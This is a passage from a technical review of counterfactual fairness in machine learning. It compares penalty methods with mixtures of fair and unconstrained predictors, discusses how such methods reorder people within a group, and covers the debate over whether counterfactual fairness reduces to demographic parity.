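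On the credit data, the penalty lowered the trees' precision from 0.96 to 0.89. The share of approved customers who default therefore nearly tripled, from 4% to 11%, which a lender would notice. The penalised trees were still more precise than logistic regression without a penalty, so the choice of model mattered as much as the penalty.

The penalty hardly changed logistic regression's results on the credit data. Di Stefano and colleagues conjecture that the model is too simple to learn the direct effect of the protected attribute when it does not receive that attribute as an input. If so, the penalty had little to remove, and the small loss of accuracy is weak evidence of how much a more capable model would lose.

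None of these numbers is a counterfactual gap. The difference between groups includes indirect effects, which this method deliberately permits, so the remaining 0.06 on the Adult data need not be a failure. The distinction is clearer in a synthetic dataset, where membership of group 1 raises the log-odds of a positive outcome by 1.25 directly and by another 1 through four features. The dataset also has two proxy features that reveal a person's group but do not affect the outcome.

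With the direct-effect penalty, the weights on the proxies shrank towards zero, while the features that carry the indirect effect kept weights similar to those of features unrelated to group. A penalty on demographic parity removed nearly all of the difference between groups, but its predictions were generally less accurate and its weights were far from those that generated the data. The direct-effect penalty is therefore more accurate partly because it removes only the direct effect of group and leaves the indirect effect in place.

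### Mixing a fair model with an unconstrained one

Zhou and colleagues did not test a penalty, but their experiments provide a useful standard for judging one. They take a fair predictor and mix its predictions with those of an unconstrained model:

$$
\hat Y_{\text{mix}} = s\,\hat Y_{\text{unconstrained}} + (1-s)\,\hat Y_{\text{fair}}
$$

Raising s from 0 to 1 produces a curve of error against unfairness without further training. The same technique makes any method that is fair by construction adjustable.

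With squared error, correct counterparts and a sufficiently flexible predictor, the squared penalty produces exactly the best mixture of the unconstrained prediction and the best fair prediction. The unconstrained prediction's share of the mixture is s = Var(A)/(Var(A) + λ). In the running example, λ = 1 gives s = 0.2. A person in group 0 with a score of 0.5 has an unconstrained prediction of 0.5 and a best fair prediction of 1, so the mixture gives 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.9, the same as the penalised predictor. In theory, a penalty can't beat this mixture. If it does worse in practice, the cause must be the training, the counterparts or a restriction on the model.

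Zhou and colleagues first used synthetic data with known counterparts. Their linear regression task is close to the running example, with X = U + A and Y = X + U + noise. A second task replaces X in the outcome with its cube. They compared their method, which averages the predictions for a person and her counterpart, with several others, including a predictor trained on U alone. These two methods had no gap, and neither did a third that uses U and an average of the two versions of the features. Of the three, Zhou and colleagues' method had the lowest error.

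Zhou and colleagues take this as support for their theorem on the best fair predictor, but the theorem does not imply that averaging is more accurate than a predictor trained on the true U. When U is independent of A, the average outcome at each U is the best fair prediction, so with unlimited data the two methods would be equally accurate. Averaging's advantage in the tests probably comes from limited data, and so reflects estimation error rather than accuracy lost by requiring fairness. The main synthetic tests used a nearest-neighbour predictor, which by default averages the outcomes of the five most similar cases. In the linear task with groups of equal size, random variation in those five outcomes adds about 0.25 to the error of a predictor based on U, but only about 0.1 to the error of an average of two separate predictions.

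The two tasks also show how much the loss of accuracy depends on the data. In the linear task, the unconstrained gap is 1 for everyone. In the cubic task, it is 3U² + 3U + 1, which has a mean square of 43. With equal groups, perfect fairness adds 0.25 to the squared error in the linear task and 10.75 in the cubic task, a difference that no method could remove. These increases are about 5% and 20% of the variance of the outcome.

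Zhou and colleagues then added errors to the counterparts. When the errors were purely random, their averaging method remained the best at every noise level. When they also shifted all the estimates slightly in one direction, the other two methods were fairer at low noise, although averaging still had the lowest error. At higher noise, averaging was fairer and had lower error.

Zhou and colleagues simulated the law school data with sex as the protected attribute, and the methods had to estimate the counterparts. They mixed every fair method with the unconstrained model and plotted error against total effect. Averaging, using a predictor also trained on estimated counterparts, had the lowest error at any given total effect. A simulation of the Adult data gave similar results. The plots show averages without error bars, so it is hard to judge how reliable the smaller differences are.

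The law school test may also be easy because it uses sex as the protected attribute. According to Heilmann and colleagues, Kusner and colleagues found that the law school data were already counterfactually fair with respect to sex. A simulation that closely copies these data would contain little unfairness, so removing it would reduce accuracy only slightly.

### Testing on generated counterparts

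In *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*, Ma and colleagues vary λ from 0 to 1 on the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute. As λ rises, both accuracy and the average squared gap fall. They measure the gap using counterparts produced by their own generators.

They also plot the distributions of predictions for men and women at values of λ up to 1,000, and the two overlap more as λ rises. This is consistent with a fairer model, but a constant predictor would also produce a perfect overlap, so the check on the spread of the predictions would be especially useful at such large weights.

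To measure the gap with true counterparts, Ma and colleagues simulated 101,570 law school records, again with sex as the attribute. They scored their method and seven others by a single number:

$$
\text{utility} = \text{accuracy} - \gamma \cdot \text{average squared gap}
$$

With the weight γ ranging from 0.1 to 1, their penalty had the highest utility, by up to about 30%, and the margin tended to grow with γ. The generated counterparts were also close to the true ones. In the two law school simulations, the generators' errors were 0.05 and 0.08 on a scale where the squared distance between people and their true counterparts is 1. This setting was favourable, however, because the simulated scores had very little random variation.

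The ranking also depends on tuning. Ma and colleagues chose λ for their own method by searching over several values, and did the same for one competitor. For four of the others, they followed the tuning procedures in earlier papers, which may not have aimed for the balance that this score rewards. Mixing each competitor with an unconstrained model, as Zhou and colleagues do, could have improved its score. The score also penalizes small gaps only lightly, because it squares them. If everyone has a gap of 0.1 in predicted probability, the average squared gap is 0.01, which at γ = 1 counts as much as one percentage point of accuracy.

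On COMPAS, Ma and colleagues compared their predictor with the official risk score:

| Measure | Official score | Penalised predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.4% | 67.5% |
| False positive rate | 42.0% | 35.2% |
| False negative rate | 26.9% | 30.3% |

Among black defendants who did not reoffend, the share rated high-risk (the false positive rate) fell by almost seven points compared with the official score, while accuracy rose. However, the official score is a weak baseline for judging how the penalty affects accuracy, because it comes from a different model that was not trained on these data. The same network trained without the penalty (λ = 0) might have been more accurate than either. False positives fell partly because the penalized network rates fewer people as high-risk, so it also misses more of those who do reoffend.

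Heilmann and colleagues address the problem of generated counterparts directly. They warn that a method tends to look better on counterparts it generated itself. Their own method, which expresses fairness as logical axioms, takes counterparts from a separate normalizing flow. They compared it with three others:

- a method by Grari and colleagues, which generates counterparts adversarially and adds a fairness penalty
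- a network trained on real records and on counterparts from a variational autoencoder, a model that compresses records and reconstructs them
- a network trained on real records and on counterparts from the same normalizing flow.

Heilmann and colleagues ran their tests on the Adult, COMPAS and law school data, with five-fold cross-validation. They measured the average squared gap, both overall and in the worst subgroup, such as one combination of sex and race. They report that their method was fairer than the three others and still made accurate decisions, especially with separate axioms for subgroups.

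The comparison with the third network is the most informative because both methods use the same counterparts and network settings, and differ mainly in whether fairness enters the objective or only the training data. The comparison with the other two is less even because those methods never saw counterparts from the flow in training, and the main test set contains them. Heilmann and colleagues therefore also trained their own method on counterparts from the adversarial generator.

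The main results give all axioms equal weight, so they show only one point on the trade-off curve. The average squared gap also doesn't show how unfairness is spread across people. A value of 0.04 could mean a gap of 0.2 for everyone, or a prediction that flips from 0 to 1 for 4% of people and no gap for the rest. Reporting the result for the worst subgroup helps only if the affected people share a subgroup.

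### A transformer for insurance

Dong and Quan developed their transformer for regulated uses such as insurance pricing. They report strong counterfactual fairness and competitive predictive performance on two imbalanced datasets, one for classification and one for regression, with a much smaller model than standard transformers. Their fairness test, like their penalty, changes only the protected attribute.

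In a small synthetic test, the penalty reduced average individual unfairness from 0.0085 to 0.0000. The data contained a protected attribute and two other binary features, one of which was correlated with the protected attribute. The outcome had a probability of 0.8 if both other features were 1, and 0.2 otherwise.

There was very little measured unfairness for the penalty to remove. Once the two informative features are known, the protected attribute adds no information about the outcome, so a model doesn't need it to be accurate. A model that predicted the true probabilities would score zero on this test, even though its average prediction would be 0.41 in one group and 0.29 in the other. Dong and Quan describe the protected attribute as affecting the outcome through the correlated feature. If so, that 12-percentage-point gap is an effect of the attribute, and the test doesn't measure it.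 A predictor can therefore get a perfect score here without losing accuracy and still not be counterfactually fair in the sense of Kusner and colleagues.

Dong and Quan saw a large loss of accuracy when they penalised predictions directly, which is the clearest negative result for ordinary penalties. Forcing the attention weights for the two groups to equal their average had a similar effect. These losses are hard to reconcile with the small ones in the other studies, since Dong and Quan's fairness criterion leaves all the other features available for prediction. One possible explanation is that λ was too large. If they set it by their usual rule, which can produce values in the billions, the penalty could have dominated training long before the network learned to predict.

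### Do penalties leave too much unfairness?

Zhou and colleagues, citing earlier experiments by Zuo and colleagues, say that penalty methods lack formal guarantees and often leave an unsatisfactory amount of bias. They are right about the lack of guarantees, since a penalty with a finite λ usually leaves some gap.

The second point depends on the method and on λ. The penalties they name include one from Garg and colleagues, which closed nearly all of the gap on non-toxic comments at λ = 1, and one from Di Stefano and colleagues, which allows indirect effects. A total effect will remain under the Di Stefano penalty even when it works perfectly, so a large total effect in such a model shows a disagreement about what fairness requires, not a failure of the penalty.

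The guarantee for methods that are fair by construction also assumes correct counterparts. In synthetic tests by Zhou and colleagues, these methods had no gap with the true counterparts but had one when the counterparts contained errors. With real data, the counterparts always contain errors. If those errors are large, the gap could exceed the one that a penalty leaves with better counterparts.

Defenders of penalties, including Ma and colleagues, reply that a developer can choose how much accuracy to give up. Ma and colleagues' higher utility scores give this argument some support, but mixing weakens it by making methods that are fair by construction adjustable too. The developer can also change the mixture after training, while a new λ requires a new training run.

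Penalised predictors still have one practical advantage over the averaging method, because they can score a new applicant without a counterfactual counterpart. Penalised predictors that also don't use the protected attribute usually lose more accuracy for the same reduction in the gap.

A direct test would compare the errors of a penalty and a mixture at equal gaps, using the same counterparts, inputs and network for both. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues ran this test, so the experiments can't show whether the unfairness that remains under a penalty comes from the penalty itself or from a λ that was set too low.

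## What the penalty does to the ranking of people within a group

Two predictors can have the same error and the same average gap but rank the members of a group differently. The ranking matters when places are limited. If a law school admits the 20 black applicants with the highest predictions, a different ranking can change who gets in.

A fair predictor preserves the within-group ranking if, of any two people in the same group, the one with the higher unconstrained prediction also has the higher fair prediction. The penalty does not require this, because it compares each person only with their counterfactual counterpart. Whether the ranking is preserved depends on how the protected attribute affects the outcome and on what information the predictor can use.

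### Measures of reordering

Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same people, one pair at a time. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same person ahead, and discordant if they disagree:

$$
\tau=\frac{\text{concordant pairs}-\text{discordant pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}
$$

Identical rankings have a tau of 1 and reversed ones a tau of −1. Without ties, the share of swapped pairs is (1 − tau)/2, so a tau of 0.9 means 5% of pairs have swapped.

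Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation between people's positions in the two rankings. For n people without ties,

$$
\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}
$$

where dᵢ is the number of places person i has moved. Squaring gives long moves more weight. If the top two of five people exchange places, tau is 0.8 and rho is 0.9. If the first person drops to last and the other four each move up one place, tau is 0.2 and rho is 0.

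Both measures have to be computed separately for each group, because a penalty is meant to move one group relative to the other. This changes the overall ranking even if nobody changes places within a group.

### One trait

The earlier solution for the squared penalty shows when the order can change. Let t = λ/(Var(A) + λ), the share of each gap that the penalty removes. The predictions for people with the same background factors are then

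$$
f_0=(1-p_1t)\,m_0+p_1t\,m_1,\qquad f_1=(1-p_0t)\,m_1+p_0t\,m_0
$$

Each prediction is a weighted average of the person's own expected outcome and the counterpart's, with the same weights for everyone in a group. If a single trait U determines the expected outcome and raises it in both groups, a person with more of U gets a higher prediction whatever the weights, so no value of λ changes the ranking within either group.

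In the running example, λ = 1 lowers the prediction for every member of group 1 by 0.4, from U + 1 to U + 0.6, so their ranking within the group doesn't change. In the cubic task that Zhou and colleagues simulated, the gap varies widely with U, but the ranking within each group still doesn't change because the expected outcome rises with U in both groups.

The penalty can change the order within a group if the trait raises the outcome in one group and lowers it in the other. Under the alternative causal model from earlier, the expected outcome is U in group 0 and 1 − U in group 1. With groups of equal size, the penalty shrinks the differences between people until everyone is tied. If group 1 is 10% of the population, its order reverses once λ exceeds about 0.11, because its members' predictions then depend more on their counterparts' outcomes than on their own.

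### Two traits

With two traits, the order can change even if both traits raise the outcome in both groups. Suppose that u₁ is a student's confidence in class and u₂ is knowledge of the law. Confidence counts twice as much in group 1, and the groups are the same size:

$$
m_0=u_1+u_2,\qquad m_1=2u_1+u_2
$$

The unconstrained gap is u₁, so the penalty changes the predictions of confident students most. In group 1, the weight on confidence falls from 2 to 2 − t/2, while the weight on knowledge stays at 1. Suppose one student in group 1 has traits (1, 0) and another has traits (0, 1.6). The last two columns of the table assume that the traits are independent and standard normal.

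| λ | Student with (1, 0) | Student with (0, 1.6) | Pairs swapped in group 1 | Pairs swapped in group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.6 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.6 | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| 4 | 1.53 | 1.6 | 3.7% | 6.0% |
| ∞ (limit) | 1.5 | 1.6 | 4.0% | 6.3% |

The confident student ranks higher when λ is below 1, ties at λ = 1 and ranks lower when λ is above 1. If the penalty is on the absolute gap, the order reverses at λ = 0.4.

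None of this shows up in the excess error, because perfect fairness adds 0.25 to the squared error both here and in the running example, where nobody changed places. Spearman's rho barely changes either. In the limit it is still 0.99 in group 1, while tau is 0.92, because most swaps are between students whose predictions were already close.

No other fair predictor avoids the problem, because perfect fairness requires one formula for both groups. That formula would have to rise with u₁ + u₂ alone to keep group 0's order and with 2u₁ + u₂ alone to keep group 1's order, which is impossible.

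### When a swap corrects an injustice

Whether the swap is right depends on how much confidence should count. For each predictor, the table shows the share of pairs of people ranked in the wrong order before the penalty and at perfect fairness. An order is wrong if it differs from the order of the fair outcomes, those that would occur without the unfair influence of the protected attribute.

| Fair outcome | Group 0 | Group 1 |
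|---|---|---|
| u₁ + u₂ | 0% to 6.3% | 10.2% to 6.3% |
| 1.5u₁ + u₂ | 6.3% to 0% | 4.0% to 0% |
| 2u₁ + u₂ | 10.2% to 4.0% | 0% to 4.0% |

In the first row, teachers overrate confidence in group 1. The penalty corrects some of the order there, including that of the two students, whose fair outcomes are 1 and 1.6. But it also gives confidence too much weight in group 0, where the order was right, and the share of wrong pairs across both groups rises from 5.1% to 6.3%. In the last row, teachers give confident students in group 0 half the credit they deserve. The penalty improves the order overall, but it wrongly swaps the two students in group 1.

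The penalty has the same effect in all three cases, because the data and the causal model are the same. It moves both groups' weights towards an average that depends on the groups' sizes. If group 1 were 10% of the population, the common weight on confidence would be 1.1, close to the majority's, whatever the fair weight was.

Two people in the same group can also swap places because the predictor does not receive the protected attribute, A. Suppose the running example has a second feature, X₂, which A does not affect, and the outcome is X + X₂ + noise. Both features have a variance of 1 within each group. Membership of group 1 adds one point to every member's score, X, so there is no unfairness within the group to correct. A predictor that receives A can subtract part of that point without changing the order, but a linear predictor without A can reduce the gap only by giving X less weight.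 At λ = 1.25, that weight has halved and 10% of pairs within each group have swapped. The share approaches 25% as λ rises further. Several of the penalised predictors described earlier do not receive A, so they can reorder people for this reason alone.

Errors in the counterparts have a similar effect. If confidence counts equally in both groups but appears not to in a small sample, the penalty changes the weight given to confidence and reorders people because of sampling noise.

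### An experiment on the law school data

The idea that fairness should preserve the order of people within a group comes from Rosenblatt and Witter's *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022). They argue that someone who does better than another member of the same group under unfair conditions should also do better once those conditions are gone. They also think people will trust a fair algorithm more if it does not reorder them inexplicably.

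They compared six ways of predicting the first-year average from race, sex and academic scores. None uses a penalty, but three come from the original work on counterfactual fairness, whose authors called them levels. All six use linear regression:

- Level 1 uses the academic scores without race or sex.
- Level 2 predicts from a latent variable, the student's inferred knowledge.
- Level 3 predicts from the residuals of the scores.
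- Listing 1 starts from the full model's prediction ȳ, measures how many standard deviations it lies from the group's average, and places it equally far from the overall average.
- Listing 2 finds the prediction's percentile within the group and replaces it with the value at that percentile of the whole population.
- The full model uses everything and has no fairness constraint.

For a person in group a, the two listings compute

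$$
\hat y=\mu+\sigma\,\frac{\bar y-\mu_a}{\sigma_a}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat y=F^{-1}\big(F_a(\bar y)\big)
$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation, F is the cumulative distribution, and the subscript a marks the version for one group. Both formulas rise with ȳ, so both keep the full model's order within each group.

Rosenblatt and Witter tested demographic parity by ranking all the predictions together and checking whether average ranks differed among four groups, one for each combination of two races and two sexes. A small p-value is strong evidence against parity.

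| Method | Root mean squared error | Increase over full model | p-value for parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.881 | – | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷⁹ |
| Level 1 | 0.933 | 5.9% | 9.8 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Level 2 | 0.936 | 6.2% | 0.951 |
| Level 3 | 0.908 | 3.1% | 6.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Listing 1 | 0.919 | 4.3% | 0.983 |
| Listing 2 | 0.921 | 4.5% | 0.998 |

Level 3 had the lowest error of the five alternatives but clearly failed the parity test. Of the three that passed, the two simple adjustments were more accurate than the latent-variable method, and they need no causal model.

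Rosenblatt and Witter then drew 40 black men at random and plotted how each method ranked them. The full model and the two listings agreed, as they must. The rankings from the three levels differed greatly from the full model's and from each other. Rosenblatt and Witter were surprised that Level 2 and the listings could disagree so much about individuals when, in their view, all of them satisfied the same definitions of fairness. They say the same experiments on loan data and simulated healthcare data corroborate the findings.

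Silva (2024), who helped create counterfactual fairness, argues in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that it is unsurprising that the levels rank people differently, because each uses different information and the academic scores predict the first-year average poorly. He also objects that Level 1 in this experiment is fairness through unawareness, whereas the original Level 1 uses only features that the protected attribute does not influence.

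Silva reran the ranking test with the students' true first-year averages as a reference. The rank correlation between the adjusted predictions and the adjusted true averages was fairly weak, so he doubts that matching the full model's order has much value. However, an order can be right and still correlate weakly with individual outcomes. In the running example, the outcomes contain noise, so even the best possible predictor puts a quarter of the pairs within a group in a different order from their observed outcomes. Silva's test shows that the full model's order is a poor guide to how two particular students will do, but not that Level 2's order is any better.

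### Why the simple adjustments had lower errors

The two listings can be more accurate than a counterfactually fair predictor because demographic parity is often the weaker requirement. *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2020) derives the most accurate predictor that satisfies demographic parity. This predictor gives the same value to people at the same percentile of their own group's predictions, so it keeps the order within each group. Chzhen and Schreuder mixed it with the unconstrained predictor, which also keeps the order because both predictors rank the members of a group identically.

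In the two-trait example, this predictor adds 0.17 to the squared error, compared with 0.25 for the best counterfactually fair one. The adjustment achieves parity and keeps everyone's place within their group, but it matches people with different traits, which can create new gaps. The student in group 1 with traits (0, 1.6) originally had no gap, because the groups differ only in how much confidence counts and her confidence is 0. After the adjustment, she receives 1.31 and her counterpart in group 0 receives 2.07, a gap of 0.76.

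If the causal model is right, the listings may therefore have lower error because they satisfy a different requirement that reduces accuracy less, rather than because they are better at counterfactual fairness.

### The dispute over demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter make a stronger claim, which is that the two requirements are basically the same. Their argument has two halves.

The first half starts from a counterfactually fair predictor, meaning that changing the protected attribute does not change anyone's distribution of predictions. If the background factors are independent of the attribute, they have the same distribution in both groups. Averaging over everyone then gives the same distribution of predictions in both groups, which is demographic parity.

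Kusner and colleagues had described this connection and its conditions in an appendix. Parity follows if the features and the protected attribute determine the background factors that the predictor uses, and if any observed features it uses are independent of the attribute given those factors. Parity can fail if the features leave the background factors uncertain. Silva adds that it can fail when the predictor uses features that precede the attribute and are associated with it, or when the developer permits some causal paths. For Berkeley admissions, *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness implies parity if there are no hidden common causes, in which case a test that rejects parity also rejects counterfactual fairness.

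The second half of the argument starts from any predictor with demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter define its prediction as the person's background factor. Parity makes this factor independent of the protected attribute. A new predictor returns the factor as its output, so switching the attribute while holding the factor fixed does not change the prediction, and the new predictor is counterfactually fair.

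Silva rejects this half because a quantity that someone has computed from the data need not be a cause of anything. His counterexample has one feature with two potential values for each person, X₀ in group 0 and X₁ in group 1, which have a joint normal distribution with correlation r. The predictor standardises the feature within each group:

$$
\hat Y=\frac{X-\mu_A}{\sigma_A}
$$

This predictor satisfies demographic parity for any correlation r between a person's two potential values, but it is counterfactually fair only if r is 1. Suppose that both potential values have mean 0 and variance 1, that r is 0.5, and that a person in group 0 has a feature value of 2. Her prediction is 2, but the prediction for her counterpart in group 1 is uncertain, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.75. Nobody can estimate r, because nobody observes the same person in both groups.

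The running example assumes that r is 1, since the same U enters both potential scores. Under that assumption, a linear predictor with parity is also counterfactually fair. Silva argues that this result depends on the causal assumption. If each person instead had a separate random term for each group, the data would look the same and no one could tell the two models apart, even with an experiment, but the predictor would no longer be counterfactually fair.

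The two sides partly answer different questions. Rosenblatt and Witter say they start with only a predictor and may choose a causal model to suit it. De Lara and colleagues similarly proved that any classifier with parity is counterfactually fair under some pairing. But a developer who trains with a penalty chooses the causal model first. In that case, Silva is right that parity does not guarantee a small gap.

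### The incompatibility example

Rosenblatt and Witter also try to prove that counterfactual fairness can conflict with preserving the order. Their example has two people, Teal and Lucas. The protected attribute is height and the background factor is charm. Exactly one of the two is charming, and each is equally likely to be that person. The predictor forecasts success for short people who are charming and tall people who are not.

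Each person has an even chance of a good prediction whether short or tall, so the predictor is counterfactually fair in the sense that changing a person's height doesn't change the distribution of their predictions. But if Lucas is charming and Teal is not, Lucas ranks ahead of Teal when both are short and behind him when both are tall.

Silva objects that the example makes one person's charm depend on the other's, which counterfactual fairness does not consider. Silva adds that it is unclear which original order the predictor should preserve. The example also depends on the weaker form of the definition. Once a person's charm is fixed, a change of height always reverses the prediction, so the gap between the two predictions is as large as possible for everyone. This predictor would therefore be extremely unfair under a penalty on individual gaps.

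Still, in the two-trait example, no counterfactually fair predictor can preserve the order in both groups, even though the people are independent and every gap is zero at perfect fairness.

### Thresholds and lotteries

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, study decisions instead of predictions and find that counterfactual fairness can remove the ranking. In their example, a college sees each applicant's race and test score and can admit only a fixed share of applicants. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect both academic preparation and the test score. Counterfactual fairness requires each applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance she would have had as a member of the other group.

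The applicant with the highest chance of admission has a counterpart who could have any score, so her chance must equal an average of the chances at every score in the other group. None of those chances is higher than hers, so the average can match hers only if all of them do. Everyone else's chance must then be the same too, so the only fair policy is a lottery that ignores test scores. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race did not affect age, it could admit people by age but still not by score.

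Nilforoshan and colleagues compare this with what a college would choose if it valued graduation and, to any degree, diversity. Such a college would set a separate threshold for each group and admit the applicants above it, which preserves the order within each group. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, some threshold policy produced both more graduates and a more diverse class than the lottery. They prove that such an improvement almost always exists under mild conditions.

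The lottery depends on how uncertain the counterparts are. If race shifts every applicant's score by the same amount, a threshold policy can be fair. In the running example, a college could require one more point from group 1 than from group 0 and treat every applicant like their counterpart. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect constant shifts to be rare, because race probably affects test scores in complex ways that vary between people.

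Silva's distinction between predictions and decisions weakens this objection to a penalised predictor. In his view, counterfactual fairness determines which information a predictor may use and leaves other aims, such as the make-up of a class, to a later step. A college could rank applicants by fair predictions and then apply its own admission rules. But the college will still need a useful ranking, and if the counterparts are very uncertain, a large penalty on every possible gap will make the ranking nearly useless.

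### Preserving quantiles instead of predictions

Plečko and Meinshausen (2019), in *Fair Data Adaptation with Quantile Preservation*, preserve a different kind of ranking. Their method, available as the software package fairadapt, changes the training data before the predictor is trained. Given a causal graph, it computes, one variable at a time, what each person's records would look like in one baseline group.

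For example, suppose a lender predicts whether customers will repay a loan, and gender affects education, which affects salary. If a woman has more education than 60% of women, the method changes her education to the level that exceeds that of 60% of men. It then finds how her salary ranks among women with her original education, and gives her the salary with the same rank among men with her new education. It adapts the repayment outcome in the same way. A developer can leave some variables unchanged if the effect of gender on them seems fair.

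The assumption that each person's conditional rank stays the same cannot be tested. If it is true, the predictor is counterfactually fair. If it is false, the predictions still satisfy demographic parity, provided the causal graph is right and the developer adapts every variable that the attribute affects. A penalty that uses wrong counterparts does not guarantee demographic parity unless the counterparts at least match the other group's full distribution.

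The method does not generally preserve the order of the final predictions, although its name might suggest otherwise. In the two-trait example, with group 0 as the baseline, it would change the expected outcome in group 1 from 2u₁ + u₂ to u₁ + u₂. The prediction for the student with traits (1, 0) would fall from 2 to 1, while the prediction for the student with traits (0, 1.6) would stay at 1.6, so their order would reverse. About 10% of the pairs in group 1 would change order, and none in group 0. If group 1 were the baseline, about 10% of the pairs in group 0 would change order, and none in group 1. The choice of baseline therefore determines which group keeps its order, whereas a penalty changes the order in both.

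### Reordering by other fairness methods

In *Reranking individuals*, Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) measured how much common fairness methods change the order within groups. They trained neural networks on five datasets and applied seven methods with default settings. None of the methods penalises counterfactual gaps, but two act during training, as a penalty does. Adversarial debiasing trains the predictor against a second network that predicts people's groups, and the meta fair classifier optimises a chosen fairness metric. Two others change the data before training. Learning fair representations replaces the features with new ones that contain less information about group, and the disparate impact remover makes the groups' features more similar while keeping people within each group in the same order on each feature.

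The table gives Kendall's tau between the original and new scores, first for the protected group and then for the privileged group. In the law data, the outcome is whether a student passed the bar exam.

| Dataset | Fair representations | Impact remover | Adversarial debiasing | Meta fair classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.00, 0.03 | 0.73, 0.76 | 0.78, 0.81 | 0.64, 0.66 |
| COMPAS | 0.15, 0.53 | 0.88, 0.96 | 0.93, 0.95 | 0.90, 0.94 |
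| Dutch census | −0.01, −0.00 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.81, 0.91 | 0.85, 0.79 |
| Law | 0.62, 0.52 | 0.88, 0.86 | 0.90, 0.91 | −0.87, −0.74 |
| Student performance | 0.25, 0.22 | 0.89, 0.89 | 0.73, 0.68 | 0.84, 0.79 |

On the Adult data, adversarial debiasing reversed the order of about a tenth of the pairs within each group. On COMPAS, its overall tau was 0.81, well below the value for either group, so much of the reordering was between groups. Fair representations preserved almost none of the original order in the Adult and Dutch data.

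Some reordering improved the predictions. On the Adult data, adversarial debiasing raised the AUROC from 0.811 to 0.834 among women and from 0.826 to 0.843 among men. Fair representations lowered it to about 0.5 in both groups, which is no better than guessing. On the law data, the meta fair classifier had an overall AUROC of 0.12, which means its ranking was nearly the reverse of a good one. Goethals and colleagues think this shows how random the effects can be, but a fault in the default settings or in the coding of the outcome could also explain it.

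Retraining a network from a different random start also changes some people's order, so not all of the reordering comes from the fairness methods. These results don't show how much a counterfactual penalty reorders people, because the methods differ so much from each other.

The other three methods adjust decisions after training and leave the scores alone, so their tau is 1. This can be misleading because tau compares only scores. One of the methods meets its fairness target by flipping decisions at random, so a person with a high score can lose a place to someone in the same group with a low one.

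### Does a biased order deserve protection?

Goethals and colleagues consider people who each have a fair probability of success and a biased score from a model trained on biased data. They prove that if the biased scores never reverse the order of the fair probabilities within a group, the best fair decisions need only a separate threshold for each group. For example, if women are 10% less likely than men with the same education to have a high income, and this is unfair, a threshold that is 10% lower for women corrects it without changing the order within either group. Reordering people within a group makes sense only if the bias also affects their order.

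Many methods reorder people without assuming any such bias. Goethals and colleagues recommend using these methods only if they improve the ranking within groups, and otherwise keeping the original scores and setting a separate threshold for each group. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) cites a benchmark in which Cruz and Hardt similarly found that methods that act before or during training never gave a better trade-off than group thresholds applied to the best classifiers.

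Favier and Calders (2024), in *"Patriarchy Hurts Men Too." Does Your Model Agree?*, argue that such comparisons are partly circular. Group thresholds are optimal if the data rank the members of each group correctly, so calling them the best method assumes that bias doesn't affect this ranking. Several common ideas about fairness depend on the same assumption, including that the more accurate of two equally fair models is better.

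Their example is a model that screens CVs and unfairly favours men. One man writes his CV in the third person and another writes his in the first person. The model prefers the man who uses the third person because the word "he" makes his gender easier to detect. Both men belong to the favoured group, but the bias has put them in the wrong order, and a fair model should raise the other man's ranking. More generally, bias may most harm people who resemble the stereotype of another group.

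Ordinary classifiers can also rank people badly within a group. *On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers* (2023) finds that people who are not US citizens have a greater than 0.3 probability of suffering unfairness relative to others in their group, compared with almost zero for people born in the US. Their rankings may therefore be least trustworthy in the minority groups that a fairness method is supposed to help.

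There are still good reasons not to change the order without an explanation. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) warns that a system can satisfy group fairness by choosing less qualified members of a protected group. If those members then do badly, the group gets a poor record, which seems to justify the original discrimination. A rejected applicant may also reasonably ask why someone from the same group with weaker scores got the place.

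A developer can answer that question if the reordering comes from a specific claim about bias that others can dispute, such as "Teachers gave this group too much credit for confidence." Saying "The predictor was not allowed to use race, so it gave less weight to your test score" explains the change but does not show that the new order is fairer. If the developer believes that bias shifts everyone in a group by the same amount, a penalised predictor that receives the protected attribute should keep the original order, and any substantial reordering suggests a problem with the training or the counterparts. If the developer believes that bias rewards some traits more in one group than in another, keeping the original order would preserve part of the bias.

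Group thresholds and predictors that use the protected attribute treat two people with identical records differently if they belong to different groups. Goethals and colleagues note that this may be unlawful in some contexts, and that the developer may not have access to the attribute. In either case, methods that act before or during training may be better, even if they worsen the ranking within groups.

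## Why error on biased outcomes misjudges a fairer model

The excess errors in the previous sections measure how far predictions are from the observed outcomes. If discrimination influenced those outcomes, a model that reproduces the discrimination scores well, and a model that removes it appears less accurate. Their ranking can reverse when error is measured against fair outcomes, which are outcomes without the unfair influence of the protected attribute.

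### The running example against fair outcomes

Suppose the one-point effect of group membership on observed outcomes in the running example is entirely unfair, with half of it an advantage for group 1 and half a disadvantage for group 0. The fair outcome is then U + 0.5 + noise for everyone.

For a person in group 0 with a score of 0.5, the expected fair outcome and the best fair prediction are both 1. Predicting 1 instead of the unconstrained 0.5 raises her expected squared error by 0.25 when error is measured on observed outcomes and lowers it by 0.25 when error is measured on fair outcomes.

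The table shows the excess error of the squared penalty for the observed outcome and for three assumptions about the fair outcome.

| λ | Observed outcome | Fair outcome U + 0.5 | Fair outcome U + 1 | Half of the gap is fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 | 0 |
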